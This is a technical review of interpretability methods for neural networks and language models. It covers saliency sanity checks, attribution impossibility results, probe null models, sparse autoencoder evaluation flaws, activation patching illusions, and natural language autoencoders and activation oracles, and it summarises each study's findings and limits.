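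The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining the relationship between images and labels. For example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations did not change, the explanations would have nothing to do with the diagnoses.

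The networks were Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation between pixel scores, keeping their signs
- the same correlation after removing the signs
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images
- the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map

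Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network to give cleaner pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

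The result for integrated gradients was mixed. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Without the signs it stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The reason is that integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradients are pure noise. (Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as having passed both tests, which leaves out this half of the result.)

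Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model. People expect an explanation of a bird photograph to show the bird's outline, so a map that merely traces edges looks plausible even though it is not faithful to the model.

### Do the tests condemn the method or the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but argue that the 2018 experiments did not show that guided backpropagation fails to produce such maps. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network may too. The two networks' maps can then look alike even if the method is working properly.

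They therefore designed tasks where the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed in all three. In the last two, both its maps and those of plain gradients also highlighted the correct object.

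These experiments show that guided backpropagation can reveal something about a model, but not that its maps on the original tasks do. If a map of a digit would look the same for almost any network, it isn't evidence about the particular network being explained, even if it happens to be correct. So the test is better at ruling out a particular use of a method than the method itself. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing the test may be too weak a requirement to help choose between methods. A map can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong both before and after.

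Later work supports the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied four saliency methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs. It scored how visibly the saliency maps changed when the networks' weights were randomized, with higher scores meaning greater sensitivity to the weights.

| Detector | Two versions of guided backpropagation | Two versions of integrated gradients |
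|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. They attribute this partly to EfficientDet-D0 lacking the units at which guided backpropagation discards negative values, which reduces the method to an ordinary gradient. The numbers are rough because they rest on only 15 images and scores assigned by eye. The experiment also exposed a weakness in SSIM, one of the measures. Guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern on Faster R-CNN that raised the SSIM score even though the pattern's center had moved.

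Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews the dispute in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and similarly argues that no such test can certify a saliency method independently of the task. Researchers have since made random-network comparisons for probes and SAEs too, and they still disagree about which comparisons are fair.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Attribution scores may not show something as simple as whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant, even if the method passes every randomization test and the researcher reports the baseline and computes the scores exactly.

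Suppose two models each have one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second, g, rises steeply to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method must give their only input a score of 1. The score therefore can't show whether a small increase in x would raise the output, as it does for f, or lower it, as it does for g.

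*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalizes this kind of example to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. This extends the problem to models with many inputs. If a model adds up separate functions of each input, SHAP and integrated gradients score each function by itself, and any of them could bend as g does without changing any score. The paper proves that the scores from such methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near an input.

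This depends on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include functions that can change near the input while staying the same elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. For a linear model with weights w, the integrated gradients score is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ, so anyone who knows the baseline can recover the weight. Second, the comparison points must lie outside the region the question is about. If the baseline in the example were 0.99 rather than 0, the score would be positive for f and negative for g.

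The theorem is also a worst-case result. The scores come with no guarantee, but a typical network might still behave better than g. The proof covers interventional SHAP and does not settle whether the result holds for conditional SHAP.

The auditor can still answer the question with gradients or by rerunning the model. Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they give the right direction for small enough changes. At x = 1, the slope is positive for f and negative for g. For larger changes, the auditor can run the model on the changed input. At x = 1.1, the output of f is higher than at x = 1, and the output of g is lower. The auditor has to choose which change to test, but an auditor with a definite question has usually done so already.

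The theorem limits what anyone can learn from an attribution method that has both completeness and linearity. Other papers sometimes report it incorrectly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about strongly correlated inputs. No ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it has no ties. This is because, if x₁ and x₂ carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on x₁, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on x₂. A complete ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets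 they surveyed.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP scores, which gives interchangeable features equal scores. The average is a reasonable summary of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it could mislead an auditor because a lender uses one model rather than an average of 25. If that model relies on x₁ alone, equal scores again credit x₂, which the model ignores.

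### Tracing failures to choices

Sarpong and Commey organize attribution methods by their hidden choices and match each choice with the failures it can cause. The table follows their scheme and adds the cases above.

| Choice | What can go wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Using the gradient at a single point | Saturation hides an input that matters | Average the gradient along a path, or test a larger change |
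| Baseline | An input equal to its baseline scores zero; another baseline gives different scores | State the baseline and repeat with another |
| Conditional averages for absent features | An ignored input gets credit because it predicts one the model uses | Use interventional values |
| Separate draws or artificial edits for absent features | Scores reflect behavior on inputs that never occur | Restrict the edits to realistic combinations |
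| Changing the rules of the backward pass | The map may hardly depend on the weights | Randomize the weights, on a task where the correct map should change |
| Random sampling | Scores vary with the seed | Take more samples and report the variation |
| Treating influence on the model as a relation to the label | A suppressor looks like evidence for or against the label | Check the association in the data |

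Only some of these failures produce distracted explanations, which highlight inputs the model ignores. Conditional averages credit ignored inputs by definition when those inputs are correlated with ones the model uses, and more computation won't remove that credit. Sampling can credit ignored inputs by chance, for example when LIME fits its simple model to too few altered inputs. Guided backpropagation can highlight them because its map may follow the edges in an image whether or not the model uses those edges.

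Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. It includes the baseline, the definition of v, the random seeds and the result of at least one randomization test. Full reporting is not always enough. In the example of f and g, the baseline is known and both scores are exact, but an applicant would still not learn whether more income would help.

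## Why do methods that read internals find structure the model does not use?

An auditor who distrusts attributions can instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Activations contain a lot of structure that never affects the output, and some of it is present before training. A method that searches activations for structure will therefore nearly always find some, and the auditor still has to show that the model learned it and uses it.

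### Sentiment in an untrained network

The simplest demonstration is the experiment on an untrained copy of BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Besides training a probe for sentiment, the researchers averaged the activations over each of 300 film-review sentences at every layer. For each layer, they computed the principal components of these averages (the directions along which the averages vary most) and tested every component for a correlation with the review's label, positive or negative. Some of the correlations were "significant" at p < 0.05, even though the network was untrained.

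A p-value below 0.05 means that a correlation at least this strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship. That is tolerable for a single test, but testing 50 components in each of 12 layers, for example, takes 600 tests. Even if none of the components is related to sentiment, about 600 × 0.05 = 30 will pass. Weak correlations can also pass. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough, although such a component accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the labels.

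The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold would become 0.05 ÷ 600, or about 0.00008, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.23 to pass. According to the paper, its own correlations would probably disappear under such a correction, and this is the easy case.

The correction does not remove the probe's result, because the probe's better-than-chance accuracy on unseen sentences is not a fluke of repeated testing. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so reviews that contain "great" have different averages from reviews that contain "awful", and a probe can learn the difference. This relationship is real, so more reviews would make the result more significant. But it doesn't show that the network works out sentiment, because the network only preserves information about the words, which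 the probe learns to associate with sentiment.

### The null-model test

A fairer comparison is with the same probe on a random network, rather than with guessing. The test has four steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Build B null models with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Apply the method to each of them, with the same data and settings.
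4. Count the null models that score at least as well as the trained network. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1).

For example, if 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough for a single test to get below 0.05. An auditor who checked all 12 layers of BERT and applied the Bonferroni correction would need at least 239 random networks.

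*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran the test on three kinds of probe, each time with 100 null models.

| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer is much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech of each word (BERT) | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better, by a much smaller margin |
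| Location of places from their names (Pythia-160M) | Better even before the first layer | The final layers are better |

For the location probe, the researchers randomized everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the model's apparent map of the world was in its embeddings. The model did learn this map, since the embeddings are also trained, so the test shows only how little the later layers added to it. A null model with random embeddings would have tested something different, so the paper recommends reporting which null was used.

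The sentiment result is also easy to overstate. The test's failure to find a difference between BERT and the random networks does not show that there is none, and the gap between them widened in the later layers. The test also does not show what information the model uses. A trained classifier may rely heavily on the words "great" and "awful", which a random network preserves too, and training may add information that a probe can read but that never affects the output.

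### Encoded or used

Researchers call a property encoded if it can be read from the activations, and used if the model's output depends on it. A probe tests only whether a property is encoded, and even that result can be unreliable because a powerful probe can learn the answers by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this. They give every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 1, and train the same probe to predict it. Nothing in training would lead the model to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must be memorizing. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the arbitrary labels, the 97% is little evidence that the model encodes parts of speech. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 60% would be better evidence.

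To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to remove it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues find the directions from which a probe can read the property, delete them from the activations and run the rest of the network. If the model's predictions barely change, they probably didn't depend on the deleted directions. If they do change, the deletion may simply have damaged the network, so it's worth comparing the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

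Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also need to be tested with a removal experiment, though their readable labels make that step tempting to skip. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a relative of the SAE that are both active when a Claude model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both respond most strongly to text about the color green, and both make words about green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

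The feature that seemed inactive was connected to later features for writing colors as code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Its label was therefore roughly right, but the feature had no detectable effect on the answer about grass.

Anthropic then collected ten groups of such look-alike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random rankings would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 using the standard descriptions, and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one was connected to. Ten groups is a small sample, but ranking features from the standard descriptions alone seems to be not much better than guessing.

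### Features in random transformers

An SAE approximates an activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where the d's are the learned directions and nearly all of the z's are zero for any given input. Nobody knows the model's true features, so researchers judge an SAE indirectly. They measure explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the sum reproduces. They also have one language model write a label for each feature and test whether the label predicts where the feature is active.

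Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on random networks do surprisingly well on these measures. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of them. A Llama model labeled 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest.

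The score carries some information, because it fell almost to chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers. It seems to detect consistent structure from any source, and language has a lot of it. Suppose the embeddings are already sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can recover much the same features after the random layer as before it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve or even increase this sparsity, though they leave open which explanation matters more.

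The features of random networks did differ in one respect, as they tended to be active on only one token or a handful of tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. A label such as "the word 'because'" may therefore be accurate for a feature in a random network, and earn a high score, without describing anything the network learned.

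Earlier comparisons were more favorable to SAEs. According to Heap and colleagues, label scores separated trained from random networks in a one-layer language model, and SAEs recovered much more from a trained chess model than from a random one. They also stress that their own result is about the scores. A high average score doesn't show that SAEs find something extra in a trained network, though they may well do so.

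### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were far more common than others, as in real models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common. This is discouraging for auditors because a hidden behavior that rarely occurs would probably involve rare features.

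(TopK keeps only a fixed number of features active for each input. When all the directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs almost none. The failure isn't built into every SAE.)

On real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This second version's labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, and it did as well as them or better in tests of editing one fact about a city without changing others.

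Those numbers are less damaging than they look, because the directions in the second version can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the SAE did clearly worse at editing facts (0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74). In a comparison that used another SAE design, fixing the directions reduced explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58.

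One test picks the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. On this test, even the completely fixed directions matched the trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70. Each SAE had 73,728 features, so some would match almost any concept by luck, which is the same problem as with the 600 tests but with over a hundred times as many chances. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and the evidence doesn't support a much broader conclusion.

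### A living room in English only

If SAE features matched the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on raw activations across 113 datasets. They varied the amount of data, the class balance and the number of wrong labels. Adding SAE probes to a researcher's set of methods brought no consistent gain under any of these conditions.

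Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example in another language. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on the altered versions. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the best feature was labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English and not active at all on the French. The feature detected the English phrase rather than the concept in its label, so an auditor who relied on it to monitor a multilingual model would miss the same content in French.

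Other labels were wrong. A feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, apparently because it responded to punctuation and more of the ChatGPT texts in the dataset ended with a period.

This last discovery can also count in favor of SAEs, since a readable feature exposed a flaw in the dataset. But the researchers could find the same flaw with an ordinary probe by looking at which words activated it most. They acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for general usefulness, that better SAE probes might perform better, and that ready-made labels are convenient. Separate experiments test whether SAEs are useful for auditing.

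### One huge direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identified a more specific fault in how researchers score SAEs and rank their features. Many language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. The model uses these values to control where it directs its attention, but they are so large that the first principal component accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

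This inflates explained variance. If one direction holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly and gets only half of everything else will score 99.5%. In general, when an SAE reproduces the dominant direction almost exactly,

(share of the remaining variance left unexplained) ÷ (share of total variance left unexplained) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − w)

where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total left 33% of the rest unexplained.

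The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of features. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose the dominant direction is v and an activation contains 10v. An SAE can represent this with one feature that points along v, or with two that point partly sideways:

10v = 5(v + u) + 5(v − u)

The sideways parts cancel, so any u works, and SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different ones. Removing the first feature leaves 5v − 5u. The −5u corresponds to nothing in the original activation and disrupts the model. In four models that Delisle and Tan examined, removing only the sideways part of the top features did 88–100% as much damage as removing the features completely. The features looked vital largely because removing them broke a cancellation inside the SAE.

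In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. One would instead expect the features most important to the model to be the easiest to find again.

Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting the dominant direction, training the SAE on what is left, and adding the direction back afterwards. Across the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding from the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction worked about as well. Both fixes also made edits more successful. In a test that used top-ranked features to switch a model between "is" and "are", the second fix raised the success rate in Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 32%, though only to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

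Not every SAE has the problem. The two Gemma models in the study showed no such reversal, and SAEs with a penalty on the size of the z's avoided it in every model. Several widely used public collections, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, had nearly the same error with and without the dominant direction. Even after the repair, a more general instability remains, with only 44–68% of all features recurring from one seed to another.

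### When removing a cause changes nothing

Interventions are meant to measure what the model uses, but a removal that changes nothing is ambiguous. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. Some SAE features responded strongly to one name, and removing such a feature weakened the model's preference for that name. But when Munigety removed 15 of these features together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The features contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it, so something else must have carried the same information.

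The smallest network with this property is the one from the earlier example. It copies its input X to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1 (an OR gate). The table shows what the network does in each experiment and what three proposed circuits predict.

| Experiment | Network's output | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
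| X = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, A switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1, both switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The standard circuit test uses only the first two rows, which is why all three circuits pass it.

In the third and fourth rows, switching off A or B alone does not change the output. These measurements are correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither A nor B plays a part, because then the network could not output 1 in the first row. The third row shows only that A is not the only route.

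A few experiments are enough to test two known components, but in a real network researchers don't know which components back each other up. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Testing them one at a time takes 144 experiments, testing every pair takes 10,296, and testing every group of three takes 487,344. Some backups also work only on certain inputs. Running more experiments never hurts, since each can only rule out explanations, but nobody can run every possible one.

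### Patching a pathway that was asleep

An intervention can also err in the other direction, by producing an effect through a route the model doesn't normally take. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. A finer version copies only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. If the output changes as it would have done for the other input, the direction looks like the place where the model stores the difference between the inputs. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described how this can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

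A toy network has three internal numbers, P, Q and R. P and Q are both copies of the input X, and R is 0 on every real input. The output is P + 2R, so the network uses P and ignores Q. Setting R to a nonzero value would change the output, but R has no effect on real inputs.

When X = 0, the numbers (P, Q, R) are (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. When X = 1, they are (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1. We then patch the second run's component along the diagonal halfway between Q and R into the first run. Because Q is 1 in the second run, the patched numbers are (0, ½, ½), and the output becomes 0 + 2 × ½ = 1.

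The patch turned the output for X = 0 into the output for X = 1, which is a perfect result by the usual standard. But the direction combines a number the network ignores with a number that never varies, and the patch did not involve P, which the network actually uses to produce its output. Patching Q alone or R alone leaves the output at 0, which exposes the illusion.

In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. The objection has some merit for real networks, where few numbers are exactly zero and a dormant pathway may differ from a weakly used one only in degree, but it doesn't make the diagonal a good explanation of the toy network. An auditor who finds a direction by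 optimizing for a change in the output should at least check that its parts vary on ordinary inputs.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers use causal abstraction to make a more ambitious claim, that a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, a network might be given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" to complete. A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

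To test whether a network does this, researchers train an alignment map, which is an invertible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates should hold the variable. The researchers run the network on one sentence, replace those coordinates with their values from another sentence, convert the result back into an activation, and let the network finish. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

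Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, without this restriction, essentially any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that, at each layer, every input produces a different activation and every possible output can be produced by some activation. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, applies the algorithm itself, and selects an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

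The experiments go further than the theorem, which only covers networks that can do the task. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the names task in randomly initialized Pythia models. They could also align the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The most complex map fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the first step, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000.

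Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100% only once training was complete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports using only linear maps on the grounds that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly. There are possible examples in smaller networks, including one trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The restriction is therefore a reasonable bet for language models, but a researcher who relies on it is assuming part of what they want to find out about how the model represents variables. It also doesn't fully protect against finding structure the model does not use, because Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

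The map was also trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with another. The nonlinear maps had low accuracy on the new names. A map that had found the variable in the network should have worked for any names, since the algorithm depends only on the order in which they appear.

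## Why do written descriptions of activations contain false claims?

A flexible enough alignment map can make a network appear to run an algorithm it doesn't run, because the map can perform the computation itself. Using a language model to describe activations carries the same risk, since it can write a convincing paragraph about almost anything. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) contain many false claims, even about the text the target model was processing, where claims are easiest to check.

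### A round trip through English

To build an NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations, the verbalizer turns them into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activations. For each activation, the steps are:

1. The target model reads some text. The researchers take its activation *h* at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
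2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A placeholder token marks where the vector goes, and a rescaled copy of *h* replaces that token's embedding.
3. The verbalizer writes a description *z*, which consists of four or five short passages.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads *z* and computes an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.

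The loss is the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start, because a plain copy of the model has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. They showed texts cut off at a random point to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an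 FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

In the main stage, the verbalizer writes new descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The FVE rises to 0.6–0.8. Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), on the principle that translating a good translation back should recover the original.

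### What the loss leaves out

The description affects the loss only through the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. Suppose there are two kinds of activation, one from recipes and one from texts about dogs, and the verbalizer writes "dogs" for the recipes and "a recipe" for the dogs. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it rebuilds every activation perfectly. More generally, if the verbalizer rewrites its descriptions in any reversible way and the reconstructor undoes the change, the loss stays the same, so false descriptions can fit as well as true ones.

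The warm start makes true descriptions more likely, because Claude's summaries are based on the actual text and the reconstructor begins as a language model that already connects the word "dogs" with dogs. But the penalty in the main stage discourages change whether or not the change makes the description less true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered the summaries to see how much the warm start matters. They trained NLAs for the language model Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. For one NLA, they added the same sentence, a call to destroy Carthage, to every summary. The main stage of training removed the sentence from the NLA's descriptions within 100 of about 780 steps. The descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never varies takes up space without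 helping to identify the activation.

For another NLA, they asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false.

| | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means judged true of the text by Claude Opus 4.8, not convincing to a reader. By the end, the NLA with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the control but made less than a tenth as many true claims.

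Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. Claude also nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the last word seems to matter a great deal. An NLA whose warm start used only the final passage of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. So the reconstructor may have relied on a correct quotation and a rough theme rather than learning to decode falsehoods. Either way, citing a high FVE as evidence that a description is true would be a claim mismatch.

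### Which claims to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and checked them against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records gave the correct theme but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly close to the subject, but others had no obvious source. Anthropic gives the example of a description that attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain them.

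Repetition is one sign that a claim is true. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred from token to token were more likely to be true. This makes sense if neighboring activations share information while the verbalizer generates different false details each time. However, false claims caused by a consistent bias in the verbalizer would also recur, so checking for repetition should detect random errors better than systematic ones.

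The other sign comes from the reconstructor. The researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, over many descriptions, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting related ones worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. For a single claim, the measurement was too noisy to be more than a weak check.

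The two models might also develop a private code, in which words no longer have their ordinary meaning. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To look for subtler codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Removing contradictions or cutting the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also remove information.

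Passing these tests is good evidence that the verbalizer isn't using a code that depends on exact wording or order, but it is little evidence that the descriptions are true. A false claim is still false when translated into French, so the verbalizer that swapped recipes and dogs would pass all of these tests.

All these measurements concern claims about the text. An auditor usually cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", but can't check those against any text.

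### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations together with a question and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
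- requests to predict the words just before or after the activations

Unlike an NLA, an oracle is trained directly to give correct answers. But researchers can only write training questions whose answers they already know, and auditors want to use oracles for questions that nobody can answer yet.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training models on invented facts about 100 fictional people. They gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, then asked for that person's favorite food, sport and so on. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained one, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have read something from the activations. But most answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle will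 often answer even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. (Some facts may also have been missing from the activations, in which case no method could have read them.)

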